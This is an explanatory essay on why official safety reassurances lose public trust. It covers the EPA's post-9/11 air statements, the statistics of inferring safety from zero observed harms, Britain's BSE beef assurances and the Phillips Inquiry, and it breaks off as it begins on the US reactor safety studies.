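# When expert safety reassurances about a technology lose public trust

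## What a safety reassurance claims, and the ways it can be wrong

A safety reassurance is a public statement by experts or officials that a hazard is absent, remote or under control. Governments have issued them about food, reactors, fallout and vaccines, and biologists about genetic engineering. Companies that build artificial intelligence now issue them about their own models. Many of these statements have held up, but some proved false, and others were made with far more confidence than the evidence supported. In a few well-known cases, the public stopped believing the people who made them. Statisticians, psychologists and risk communication specialists have studied how this happens.

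Many reassurances amount to saying, "There is no evidence that X harms people, so it is safe." The speaker is claiming that X does little or no harm, and also that somebody has looked hard enough that harm would have shown up, since otherwise the lack of evidence would not support the conclusion. The speaker is also asking to be believed, and usually assumes without saying so that people are taking the precautions on which the safety depends.

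Each of these claims can be wrong even if the others are right. The speaker may be right that X is harmless but overconfident, because nobody yet had the data to know it. X may be harmless only if factories follow a rule that they are ignoring. Or the whole reassurance may be true and well supported, but listeners may still have good reason to doubt a speaker who has hidden things from them before.

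### The air in Lower Manhattan

On September 18, 2001, a week after the World Trade Center towers collapsed, Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told New Yorkers that their air was safe to breathe. *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded that the agency had lacked the data and analysis for so broad a claim. Sampling for fine particles did not begin until September 21, and results for dioxin and PCBs (two groups of toxic chemicals) in outdoor air did not arrive until September 28. The agency did have asbestos data, but the laboratory could not analyze 24 of the 69 air samples because dust had clogged their filters. More than a quarter of the dust samples contained over 1% asbestos, the agency's benchmark. That benchmark was the smallest amount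 that one microscope method could measure and had no basis in health.

EPA officials told the inspectors that "safe" had referred only to long-term effects, only to the general public and not to workers at the site, only to outdoor air, only to healthy adults and only to asbestos. Of those five limits, the agency's 2001 press releases generally stated just the one about workers. The agency also believed that residents should have their dusty homes professionally cleaned. Its communications chief said that a press release had included this advice until an official of the White House Council on Environmental Quality removed it. Many residents went home, and a study indicated that most of them had not followed the recommended cleaning practices.

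The agency did better on the hazard itself. More than a year after the attacks, its research office concluded in a draft evaluation that the outdoor air was unlikely to have made people in the area ill. That conclusion excluded site workers without respirators and the public's exposure in the first few days. Outside experts generally agreed that airborne asbestos beyond the site had not significantly raised the long-term risk. Whitman's statement was therefore probably right on the evidence available in 2003, within limits that hardly anyone had heard. But it was still overconfident, since the research office warned in the same draft that the data were too preliminary for reliable numerical predictions, and the inspectors thought the question might stay open for years.

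In September 2026 New York City released more than 170,000 pages of records. *NYC unveils records suggesting officials knew air was unsafe after 9/11* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they suggest city officials knew of the danger while saying otherwise. *NYC government misled public on 9/11 air quality, newly released documents suggest* (Chayes, 2026) reports that almost a year after the collapse, tests near the site were still finding asbestos everywhere they were done. Illnesses related to the attacks now number more than 97,000. That total does not by itself show how many came from outdoor air away from the site, and detecting asbestos is different from measuring a harmful dose, so neither finding settles whether the 2003 draft was right. The records bear more directly on whether officials were honest. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that trusted leaders had lied, which is a different kind of failure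 from the one Whitman admitted in 2016, when she told The Guardian that she had been wrong.

### Competence trust and honesty trust

Competence trust is the belief that a speaker knows the subject, while honesty trust is the belief that the speaker is telling all they know and has the listener's interests at heart. People may trust a company toxicologist's competence but doubt their honesty, and may trust a family doctor's honesty even though the doctor has no training in toxicology. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, made a similar distinction, and in their experiment an adviser's past accuracy and shared values each affected trust separately.

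An honest mistake mainly damages trust in the speaker's competence. Overconfidence can also damage trust in the speaker's honesty, because a listener who later learns how weak the evidence was cannot easily tell whether the speaker failed to notice or chose not to say. In *Communication challenges associated with the expression of uncertainty*, a review for the British environment department, Barnett and Weyman (2016) judged that denying uncertainty is likely to come across as dishonest.

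A reassurance can mislead without anyone lying, when the people who announce it leave out the doubts of those who assessed the risk. The EPA inspectors found no sign that the agency had tried to conceal its monitoring data. Yet the draft of its September 16 press release reported higher asbestos levels in dust on one downtown street and raised a concern for office workers about to return there. After the White House council's edits, the published version described air quality as "not a cause for public concern". *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in a claim of danger, the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. An official review found no deliberate distortion, but it found that the public version had dropped or blurred warnings about the limits of the intelligence.

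### Risk, uncertainty and error bounds

A hazard is anything that can do harm. A risk is the chance that it will, combined with how bad the harm would be. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about that chance or about what the harm might be.

The Defra Science Advisory Council's *Communicating Risk* (2017) uses a grid by the policy researcher Andy Stirling to separate four states of knowledge: risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. Ordinary flooding falls under risk because hydrologists know what floods do and roughly how often they come. Flooding under climate change falls under uncertainty because the damage is familiar but its odds aren't well known. Ambiguity applies when specialists dispute what the harm is or how to compare one harm with another. Ignorance applies when neither the odds nor the outcomes are well understood, as with new infectious agents of the kind that cause BSE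 ("mad cow disease"). Anyone who calls the risk "remote" in a state of ignorance is claiming knowledge that nobody has.

The council also gives an example of a reassurance with a hidden condition. According to an expert assessment of fracking, the likelihood of harm is small in "well regulated facilities". A resident who doubts the regulator will do its job can accept every technical finding and still reasonably expect a higher risk.

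Uncertainty also comes in layers, which van der Bles and colleagues illustrate with a tossed coin that someone has covered before anyone can see it. The chance of heads is one half. But that figure is itself slightly uncertain, because a coin that starts heads-up lands heads about 51% of the time, and a US penny spun on its edge reportedly does so only about 20% of the time. If the person who supplied the coin is a trickster, it may have two heads, and even a very precise estimate for an ordinary coin would be wrong. A safety estimate can also be precise but rest on a wrong account of how the harm arises.

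Error bounds give the range within which experts say the true value lies, with a stated level of confidence. Experts are overconfident when they give narrower bounds than the evidence supports, even if their central estimate is right. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a way to test for this. Experts give many ranges, each set so that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below it and a 5% chance of falling above it. If more than 10% of the true values fall outside their ranges, the experts are overconfident.

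Words without numbers can't be tested this way. Fischhoff retells a story from Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, whose board had agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the members what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 1:4 to 4:1, or from 20% to 80%, and the word "safe" is at least as vague.

### What zero cases can rule out

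"No evidence of harm" may mean that large studies found nothing, that a small study found nothing, or that nobody looked. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) recommend asking first whether any information exists, and then how large the effect could be, with error bounds. They cite a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients although a calculation had called for 1,800. The investigators declared the treatments equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

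When nothing at all has gone wrong so far, a shortcut known as the rule of three gives the upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, set out the reasoning for surgeons. Let p be the true chance that a procedure causes a given injury. One patient escapes with probability 1 − p, and n independent patients all escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the largest p at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

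(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean record of this length would occur less than one time in twenty. The approximation is good once n passes about 30.

Finding no injuries in 1,000 people is therefore still consistent with an injury rate of up to 0.3%. Even a rate that low can mean many injuries when a whole country uses the product, so the last column below applies each rate to 50 million people.

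| People observed, none harmed | Highest rate still allowed (95% confidence) | Cases among 50 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1,500 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 50 |

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a major blood-vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true rate of such injuries could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. One of the reports had already called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix.

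The rule makes two assumptions that favor the speaker. The first is that the trials are independent, but a thousand people who all ate from one clean batch provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. The second is that any harm would have appeared and been noticed by now. If a disease takes ten years to develop, two years without a case provide very little evidence of safety, however many people were exposed.

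In another respect the rule is too harsh, because it ignores what is already known from other sources. If 1,000 people drink a new brand of bottled water and stay well, nobody seriously thinks it might kill three in every thousand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such background knowledge in the estimate and reporting the full range of uncertainty, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that using several of these worst-case figures in one calculation gives a result more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests.

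With enough data, failing to find an effect can be good evidence that there isn't one. Martin Burton, writing for the medical evidence group Cochrane UK, describes how reviewers conclude that a treatment, practically speaking, does not work when they have data on large numbers of patients and detect no difference. A safety reassurance can be as credible, but it needs to state how many people were observed, how long they were followed and what rate of harm the study could have missed.

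### Why famous failures cannot give a failure rate

One bad outcome rarely proves that a forecast was bad. In October 2005, Fischhoff and colleagues asked public health experts how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most said around 10%. No pandemic followed, which fits a forecast of 10% but does not rule out one of 70%. Strictly, a single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Testing any other forecast requires a set of forecasts, to see whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. By that standard, the foreign policy experts the psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked were generally overconfident, while American rain forecasts have been about right.

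People remember failed reassurances because they lead to inquiries, lawsuits and books, and forget sound ones along with the worries that prompted them. In August 1995 Altman and Bland listed some subjects on which people were then hearing that there was no evidence of harm: violence on television, pesticide residues in drinking water, electromagnetic fields and leukemia, and the transmission of BSE from cows. They did not know how any of these would turn out. Only BSE became a well-known example of official reassurance gone wrong, so a historian who started from the well-known failures would miss the other three.

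For medicines, researchers can list every drug approved in a given period and count how many later had safety problems. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, American regulators gave early approval to 52 new cancer drugs between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 later needed some safety action, usually a new warning, and 2 left the market for safety reasons. The failure rate is 69% or 4%, depending on what counts as failure. For medicines in general, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research in which about a third of the new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 later needed significant safety action. These figures can't be applied to safety statements by ministers or scientists, because approval is not a promise that a drug has no side effects. Nobody seems to keep a comparable list of such statements.

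The causes of failure are also hard to identify because most reassurances that turned out to be right were never reexamined. A close study of one disaster can trace how a caveat disappeared or which data nobody had collected. But even if the speaker had sounded certain in every notorious case, that would be a reason to distrust certainty only if the speakers who turned out to be right had sounded less certain.

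## Britain tells the public that beef is safe, 1988 to 1996

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) is a fatal brain disease of cattle. People who eat infected tissue can develop a human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which is also incurable. In both diseases, a misfolded protein called a prion makes normal copies of the protein misfold, and the damage builds up for years before symptoms appear. Doctors already knew of ordinary Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a very rare illness that mostly affects older people, but the variant killed people who were unusually young for the disease.

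The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food acknowledged the first cases of BSE in cattle in November 1986. Its scientists soon worked out that cattle were catching the disease from feed that contained meat and bone meal, the processed remains of sheep, cattle and other animals. They suspected it had begun with sheep infected with scrapie, a related disease. Scrapie had been in British flocks for over 200 years, and nobody had found evidence that it harmed people. If BSE was scrapie in cattle, beef was probably no more dangerous than lamb.

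That comparison was the main reason for thinking that beef was safe. The science policy researchers van Zwanenberg and Millstone point out two weaknesses in it in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*. Nobody had shown that BSE came from scrapie, and experiments published in 1987 indicated that once a strain of scrapie had jumped to a new species, nobody could predict which other species it might infect. Early in 1988, one of the ministry's own senior officials told colleagues that there was no evidence that people could catch BSE, "but we cannot say there is no risk".

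Few people outside the ministry heard any of this at first. The government's chief medical officer learned of BSE only in March 1988, about 17 months after the agriculture ministry. Officials told him then because ministers had decided to keep letting farmers sell visibly sick cattle for food, and they wanted his support. He insisted on a committee of outside experts instead.

### "Most unlikely", and serious if wrong

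The zoologist Sir Richard Southwood chaired the committee. At its first meeting, in June 1988, it told the government to destroy sick cattle and compensate the farmers. Its full report came out in February 1989. In a statement introducing the report, recorded in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the government said that the risk to people appeared remote and that it was therefore "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health. The government also passed on the committee's warning that the implications would be serious if this assessment proved incorrect.

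Anyone who read the whole statement got a fair account of the committee's view. The committee had said that the risk "appears" remote, but a few paragraphs later the government was already saying, in its own voice, that the risk "is very remote", and describing its further measures as "extreme prudence". The change from "appears" to "is" removed the signal that the judgment depended on what scientists knew so far.

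The warning was the reason for taking precautions, because even a small chance of a fatal, incurable disease in a population of more than 50 million is worth considerable expense to avoid. Someone who hears only that harm is most unlikely can't tell whether the possible harm is grave or trivial, and may reasonably conclude that any rules about cattle brains are for show.

The report's advice also reflected both the science and what the committee thought the ministry would accept. The committee recommended that manufacturers keep certain cattle organs out of baby food, but it did not ask for a ban on brains in food for everyone else. Apparently healthy cattle could be carrying the disease, and no test could identify them, so a ban would have had to cover the whole British herd. Southwood explained in 1996 that the committee had felt this was a "no-goer" because the ministry already thought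 the committee's proposals were "pretty revolutionary". Ministers could then say they were following the scientists' recommendations, and the public had no way of knowing that the scientists had asked for less than they might have.

### The offal ban

In November 1989 the ministry went further than Southwood had and banned cattle brains and certain other offal from human food. The ban was precautionary, because nobody had shown that the hazard existed, but it was the most important protection British consumers got before 1996. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, the ministry acted only after one of the government's expert advisers revealed in confidence that he had recommended a similar ban to the pet food industry. Pet food makers and meat companies were about to remove the offal from their products voluntarily, and ministers did not want to look slower than them.

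The ban reduced people's exposure but could not end it. Officials picked tissues that were easy for slaughterhouses to remove and worth little. Lymph nodes and the nerves that run through the meat were probably infectious too, but cutting them out was impractical. Liver was probably infectious too, at lower levels, but it was commercially valuable. Calves under six months were exempt because slaughterhouses did not normally split their carcasses, and removing the spinal cord would have cost more. The ban also came late. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone cite an estimate that between mid-1988 and the end of 1989 people ate about 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the average incubation period.

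Ministers and officials gave inconsistent accounts of the ban. When a critic pressed them on whether BSE might be dangerous, they replied that the ban kept all potentially contaminated material out of food. At other times the ministry insisted that there was no scientific need for a ban. If beef was safe because of the ban, slaughterhouses had to follow it carefully, but the ministry was also telling them that it went further than the science required.

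Many slaughterhouses did not follow the offal ban carefully. When inspectors made unannounced visits in 1995, they found 48% of those they visited breaking the rules. A representative of the people who enforced the rules said they had got the message that there probably wasn't a problem, and that the ban was perhaps "a bit of window dressing". That is one person's explanation, and slaughterhouses may have broken the rules simply to save money. But the Inquiry that later investigated BSE reached a similar view with far more evidence.

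### The cat and the beefburger

In May 1990 vets reported that a pet cat had died of a spongiform encephalopathy, the type of disease that includes BSE and scrapie. Cats do not catch scrapie. If the cat had caught BSE from its food, BSE could infect an animal that scrapie could not, and scrapie's long record of not harming people was a poorer guide to how BSE would affect them. One cat did not prove this, but by August vets had confirmed nine cases.

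The government's most famous reassurance was its response to the news about the cat, when John Gummer, by then the agriculture minister, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of press photographers. On May 16, 1990 the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, announced that everyone could eat beef safely, including children and hospital patients. On June 7 Gummer told Parliament that British beef was "perfectly safe" and that there was "clear scientific evidence" for this.

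In May 1990, just before the government gave this assurance, its Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), a group of outside experts set up to advise ministers on BSE, told policymakers that present knowledge did not justify a categorical statement that there was no risk to humans. SEAC also drafted a paper on the safety of beef for the chief medical officer. The draft said that some offal still on sale had on rare occasions shown low levels of infectivity, and that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee of safety. Officials in the two departments circulated the draft for amendments, and one of them then assured ministers that the "most potentially inflammatory" passages were gone.

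By the summer of 1990, the warning had been lost at three points. Ministers had dropped Southwood's "serious if wrong", the public had not been told that SEAC refused to rule out a risk, and officials had softened SEAC's draft before ministers saw it. No single person had to decide to deceive anyone. Each change made the message a little more reassuring, and eventually a minister claimed "clear scientific evidence" of something the scientists had expressly declined to say.

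### A pig, a marmoset and a farmer

Over the next few years more species proved susceptible. The BSE Inquiry's *Public Pronouncements by the CMO on the human health implications of BSE* (1999), a working draft of the factual evidence, records how doctors and officials responded to each result. In August 1990 they heard that a pig had developed the disease after researchers injected it with infected cattle brain. Dr Pickles of the health department recalled that this was probably when her opinion hardened against eating cattle offal. Her colleague Dr Metters said it raised the question of whether humans might be susceptible too. SEAC thought it very difficult to draw conclusions about ordinary conditions from one experiment with one pig. It advised the government to keep the banned offal out of all animal feed, and said the result had no new implications for human health.

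In February 1992 officials learned that BSE had infected a marmoset, a small monkey. A briefing for the chief medical officer said that the finding had no particular implications for human health, but that the department was taking it seriously because a primate was affected. It suggested telling journalists that there seemed to be "no significant implications for present BSE control measures". That might well have been correct, since the offal ban already assumed that BSE could infect people. But most people wanted to know whether the disease had become more likely to infect them, and the suggested answer addressed only the control measures.

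SEAC's language also grew more confident. In 1990 it told the government that nobody could promise zero risk. In April 1992 it reported that it was satisfied that all the necessary safeguards were in place "to prevent any risk of transmission to humans". The members may have meant that the safeguards were adequate if slaughterhouses followed them, which was a big assumption. Lord Phillips, the judge who led the later Inquiry, singled out the government's reliance on SEAC for views about slaughterhouse practices as a striking example of asking experts about something outside their expertise.

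In 1992 a 55-year-old dairy farmer who had had a cow with BSE developed CJD. The doctors who published his case in *The Lancet* in March 1993 did a rough calculation of how surprising this was. About 120,000 people worked in dairy farming in England and Wales, and over a third of the farms had had BSE, so roughly 40,000 people worked with affected herds. CJD was then striking about 0.5 people per million each year. Over the two and a half years that the doctors had been counting cases, they would have expected

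40,000 × 0.5/1,000,000 × 2.5 = 0.05 cases

and they had found one. On its face that is a one-in-twenty coincidence. But the doctors had looked at many occupations, and anyone who looks at enough of them will find some odd results. They had found cases in other jobs, such as vicar and art teacher, that were even less likely by chance. They concluded that a link with BSE was "at most conjectural". The assistant chief veterinary officer told a newspaper that he did not think it was "even conjectural", and the agriculture ministry said that there were no implications for human health.

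On March 11, 1993, the new chief medical officer, Sir Kenneth Calman, told the public in a statement that there was no scientific evidence that BSE caused CJD and that Acheson's assurance of May 1990 remained valid. He had discussed the statement with Gummer, and he later said its purpose was to "allay public fears". Calman was right about the farmer, because further tests showed an ordinary case of CJD. But he was also renewing a general assurance about beef that was almost three years old, and the statement did not mention that a pig and a monkey had since caught BSE in the laboratory.

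Officials could also point out that the national CJD surveillance unit had found no change in the pattern of the disease up to April 1992. This was accurate but weak evidence that beef was safe, because such diseases can take ten years to develop and most people who had eaten infected beef had done so only in the previous several years. Even if BSE had been infecting people from the start, doctors might still have seen no cases by 1992.

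According to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, an account of the Inquiry's findings, by September 1994 new knowledge had significantly changed the scientific evaluation of the risk to humans. At least some of those making public statements knew that BSE might have infected people before the precautions came in. They did not tell the public that the assessment had changed, and they continued to say that beef was safe to eat, sometimes without qualification.

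The individual experiments were not secret, and scientists published many of them, but the public never heard the experts' revised opinion of what the results meant. A reader who saw a short news item about a marmoset experiment one week and a new assurance from the chief medical officer the next would naturally assume that the officer had considered the experiment and found nothing to worry about.

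### March 20, 1996

In 1995 doctors began to find an unusual form of CJD in people exceptionally young for the disease. By March 1996 they had identified ten cases. SEAC concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE, and on March 20 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, reported this to the House of Commons.

The European Union banned British beef exports, and Britain lost a trade worth £700 million a year. The market for British beef shrank by an estimated 36% in the following twelve months. Government departments later expected the crisis to have cost them £4.2 billion by 2001. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone calculate that compensating farmers for every visibly sick animal in 1987 and early 1988 would have cost the ministry about £1.5 million. This compensation would not have prevented the crisis, because people were also eating infected cattle that still looked healthy.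 Getting rid of the disease completely would have meant slaughtering almost the entire national herd, at a cost of £12 billion to £15 billion.

The national surveillance unit has counted 178 deaths from vCJD in Britain, the latest in 2016. In 1999 one specialist thought there might be anywhere from a hundred to a million more cases. The number so far is near the bottom of that range, although the disease has such a long incubation period that more cases could still appear. Millions of people ate beef from infected cattle, so the average beef eater's risk was very small, and Southwood's word "remote" described it tolerably well. But BSE did pass to humans, which the government had led people to think was impossible, and the consequences were as serious as Southwood's committee had warned.

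### What the Phillips Inquiry found

A new government set up a public inquiry under Lord Phillips in January 1998. The inquiry heard evidence from more than 600 witnesses and published 16 volumes in October 2000. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) criticises officials less harshly than many readers expected. It concludes that most of those responsible "emerge with credit" and that their measures were sensible, though not always timely or well enforced. It also finds that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE", because it sincerely believed that the risk to humans was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake.

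The Inquiry traced the mistake to a fear of causing a scare. Ministers and officials thought the risk was remote, so they saw public panic as the more pressing danger. Officials tried to balance alarming newspaper stories by being more reassuring than the evidence alone would justify. One witness called this "leaning into the wind". Phillips was blunter in a lecture printed in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *fst journal* (2001), describing a campaign of reassurance, "if not of sedation". He said the government had a deep-seated habit of confidentiality and assumed that people who knew too much were bound to overreact.

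This approach can go wrong even if everyone is sincere. An official who exaggerates a little to offset a newspaper's exaggeration assumes that the public will average the two. But many people don't read that newspaper, or don't believe it, so they end up believing the official's exaggeration. The official also has more to retract when the evidence changes.

The BSE Inquiry's other main criticism was that some assurances about beef did not mention that its safety depended on slaughterhouses properly observing the precautions. People took these assurances to mean that BSE could not infect humans at all. A more accurate statement would have been something like, "BSE might be able to infect people, so we have banned the riskiest parts of the animal, and if slaughterhouses follow the ban we think the rest is safe to eat." This would still have been reassuring, and it would also have made clear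 to slaughterhouse workers that their job mattered and given journalists a reason to check on them.

The people who had to carry out the precautions heard the same public statements as everyone else, and the Inquiry found that nobody had properly explained to them that BSE might endanger humans. Many believed that it did not, so they enforced the rules less rigorously. This let more infected material into food, and the beef that ministers were calling safe became somewhat less safe than their advisers assumed.

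It is hard to say how many people died because of this. When SEAC linked the first human cases to BSE, it thought the victims had most likely been exposed before the 1989 ban. Southwood later wrote in *'Too secret...too late'* that we may never be certain whether poor enforcement after 1989 caused any deaths. He was more certain that BSE would have disappeared from the herd before the first human case if farmers and feed makers had strictly obeyed the ban on feeding meat and bone meal to cattle.

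The finding that the government did not lie is fair to Gummer and his colleagues in that they seem to have believed beef was safe, and Gummer had also ended the early policy of keeping information about BSE secret. But a minister who sincerely thinks a risk is remote can still mislead people about how much anyone knows. SEAC had told policymakers that a risk could not be ruled out, and a few weeks later Gummer told Parliament that there was clear scientific evidence of perfect safety. That claim would have misstated the evidence even if beef had turned out to be safe. When people learned in 1996 that the experts had had doubts all along, they had grounds to question the government's honesty as well as its competence.

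### The Inquiry's lessons

Phillips's main lesson was that governments should tell people what they know and be willing to say "we are not sure". Vaccines were the hardest test of this. Manufacturers used material from cattle to make some of them, so there was a remote possibility that they could carry BSE. Experts judged that children would be in far more danger if their parents stopped vaccinating them, and officials took care to say nothing that might prompt this. Phillips thought their worry may well have been realistic. His committee had difficulty deciding whether officials were wrong to act on it, but concluded that they were, because in the long term people will trust what they hear about risk only if they are told the truth, "warts and all".

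That conclusion is a judgment about the long run, and the Inquiry could not prove it. Its best example was a government study of whether BSE had spread to sheep. Officials announced the study even though the possibility was alarming, and the Inquiry did not think the news had led to a boycott of lamb. This is some evidence that people do not always panic when officials admit doubt. But it was one case, in which nobody had died and the danger was still hypothetical. A government that admitted in 1990 that beef might be deadly could have faced a much worse public reaction. Psychologists have since run experiments on how people respond to admitted uncertainty.

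The Inquiry also criticized the government's use of expert committees. Ministers had handed almost every policy question to SEAC, a part-time group with more work than it could properly do. Civil servants sometimes settled on an answer in advance and drafted papers that steered the members toward it. Phillips wanted governments to ask committees precise questions within their expertise, add lay members, and publish the advice. He also wanted ministers to recognize when they did not need a committee. At the end of 1987 the agriculture ministry had asked whether it was safe to eat cattle with BSE, and its answer was "don't know". Phillips thought this was enough to justify taking sick animals out of the food supply at once. Instead the question went to the health department and then to Southwood's committee, and people ate sick cattle for at least another six months.

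### Did the ministry favor farmers?

The agriculture ministry was supposed to promote the interests of farmers and food companies and to protect the people who ate what they produced, two jobs that could conflict. The Inquiry concluded that it was not the ministry's policy "to lean in favour of the agricultural producers to the detriment of the consumer". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find this hard to reconcile with the Inquiry's own evidence.

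In February 1988 officials advised the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, to slaughter sick cattle and compensate the farmers. He refused. His private secretary recorded that he wanted to know where the money would come from and thought the plan would make the export position "much worse, not better". In June the ministry banned meat and bone meal from cattle and sheep feed but still allowed it for pigs and poultry, although its chief veterinary officer admitted privately that nobody knew whether pigs could catch BSE. A full ban would have taken away the meal producers' main market. Pig and poultry feed kept contaminating cattle feed for about six years, which greatly prolonged the epidemic.

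Southwood, who had dealt with the ministry in person, agreed with much of this criticism. He wrote that the ministry was too optimistic and too inclined to take a "soft" line with industry, and at first it intended the feed ban to last only six months. But he also asked how people would have judged the officials if they had wrecked the beef industry over a disease that turned out to be harmless to humans, which was a real possibility in 1988.

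Some evidence supports the Inquiry. The ministry accepted Southwood's advice to destroy sick cattle, and its offal ban went further than he had recommended. Some of what looks like favoritism may also have another explanation. British exports of meat and bone meal to the rest of the European Community doubled between 1988 and 1989, after the ministry had banned it from cattle feed at home, which looks like dumping a dangerous product abroad. Phillips told French senators that Britain was still selling the meal to its own pig and poultry farmers, and had told the other member states about BSE and its probable cause.

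The Inquiry's finding is too generous as a description of how the ministry made decisions, though it is defensible if it means only that nobody there set out to sacrifice consumers to farmers. In several of the recorded cases, officials or ministers gave the cost to industry as a reason for doing less, before they knew whether BSE could kill people. Comparisons with other countries, though rough, support this judgment. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report that governments that put farming and consumer protection in the same institution, such as Ireland's, generally took fewer precautions than those that separated them, such as Austria's.

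Their most interesting argument is that the reassurance itself made precautions harder to introduce, whether or not the ministry favored anyone. Once ministers had said that beef was perfectly safe, any new safety rule looked like an admission that it had not been. A small, cheap rule was almost as awkward as a big one, since people would ask why the government was stopping there.

Two episodes show officials reasoning in this way. Mechanically recovered meat, a paste that machines strip from butchered bones, often contained bits of nerve tissue. At a meeting in September 1989, officials acknowledged that it might be dangerous, but they also saw that if they banned it they might have to concede that other things were dangerous too. The minutes record that "it was agreed not to raise it". Then in February 1990, slaughterhouse inspectors warned that workers were contaminating head meat when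 they split the skull to take out the brain. The inspectors suggested removing the meat first, which would have cost very little. Ministers were inclined to act, but officials talked them out of it. One wrote that new rules would "fuel debate on BSE generally" and lead to demands about spinal cords, then nerves, then lymph nodes.

The same official also warned of grave consequences for the industry and for exports, so concern about the public message was mixed with concern for farmers. But concern about the message could have stopped the rule by itself, even in a ministry with no ties to farming. If Gummer had said in 1990 that the risk was probably small, that the government was reducing it step by step, and that eliminating it was not possible at a reasonable price, a new rule about skulls would have been another of those steps, and nobody could have called it an admission that he had been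 wrong.

### Trust, GM food and the Food Standards Agency

The Inquiry concluded that the public felt betrayed in 1996 and that confidence in government statements about risk was "a further casualty of BSE". Phillips thought people had lost trust mainly in the government and less so in scientists. In its response to the Inquiry's report, the government admitted to a "significant loss of public confidence" in its handling of food safety (*‘Significant loss of public confidence’*, Liability Risk and Insurance).

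Opinion polls do not clearly show the fall in trust. The polling company MORI asked people in Britain whether they generally trusted government ministers to tell the truth. In 1993, three years before the announcement, 11% said yes, and in 1997, the year after it, 12% did. Because the question was about ministers in general, trust in what they said about food may have dropped without affecting the answers. Trust may also have been too low already to fall much further. These polls cannot show how much BSE damaged public trust, and the claim that BSE destroyed it rests mostly on the testimony of people who were there.

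Many people have since blamed BSE for Britain's hostility to genetically modified (GM) food. The timing makes this plausible, because American GM soybeans began to reach Europe in late 1996, when people still clearly remembered Dorrell's announcement. Experts were once again telling shoppers that a new way of producing food was safe. In his lecture, Phillips cited a newspaper headline about "hush-hush" government funding for GM fish. He suspected that everything in the article was already public, and took the headline as a sign of how hard it would be to win back trust.

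But sales of one product suggest that BSE alone did not turn people against GM food. In February 1996, a month before Dorrell's announcement, two British supermarket chains began selling a tomato purée clearly labeled as genetically modified. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well for more than two years. Sales collapsed only after the autumn of 1998, when a scientist's claim that GM potatoes had harmed rats was in the news and campaigners and newspapers had taken up the issue. If BSE had made shoppers reject whatever official experts called safe, they should have stopped buying the purée in 1996. BSE may still have made them readier to believe the campaigners in 1998 and 1999, but we can't tell from the purée sales.

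The government's main institutional response was the Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000 and took over food safety from the agriculture ministry. Its main objective is to protect consumers, and it has no duty to promote farming. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2001), the agriculture minister Nick Brown explained that the agency's board met in public and published its advice to ministers. The government was also adding consumer representatives to its scientific committees. SEAC had already changed how it advised ministers. When they asked about the risk from beef sold on the bone, it set out the likely consequences of several options and stated which decisions were for ministers to make.

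Publishing the advice addresses what went wrong in 1990. If SEAC's May advice had been public, any journalist could have compared it with what Gummer told the House of Commons in June. Brown promised to publish the scientific advice behind his ministry's decisions, but he declined to promise the same for every department. Another member of Parliament pointed out that the next minister could drop the policy, and asked for a law instead. Such a law could force a minister to publish what the experts had said, but it would not by itself make anyone tell the public when the experts had become less sure of an old assurance, such as Acheson's of May 1990.

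## The American reactor safety studies and the withdrawn summary, 1957 to 1979

In January 1979, American nuclear regulators told the public in writing that they no longer stood behind the reassuring summary of a reactor accident study they had published a little over three years earlier. The government had commissioned the study largely to replace an older and much more frightening one.

### The worst case and its unknown odds

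The fuel in a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it still needs cooling. If the cooling fails, the core (the part that holds the fuel) can melt, and if the building around it also fails, radioactive material escapes. In 1957 Congress was preparing a law on compensation for such accidents, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, needed to know how bad one could be. WASH-740, a report by Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated that the worst accident studied could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

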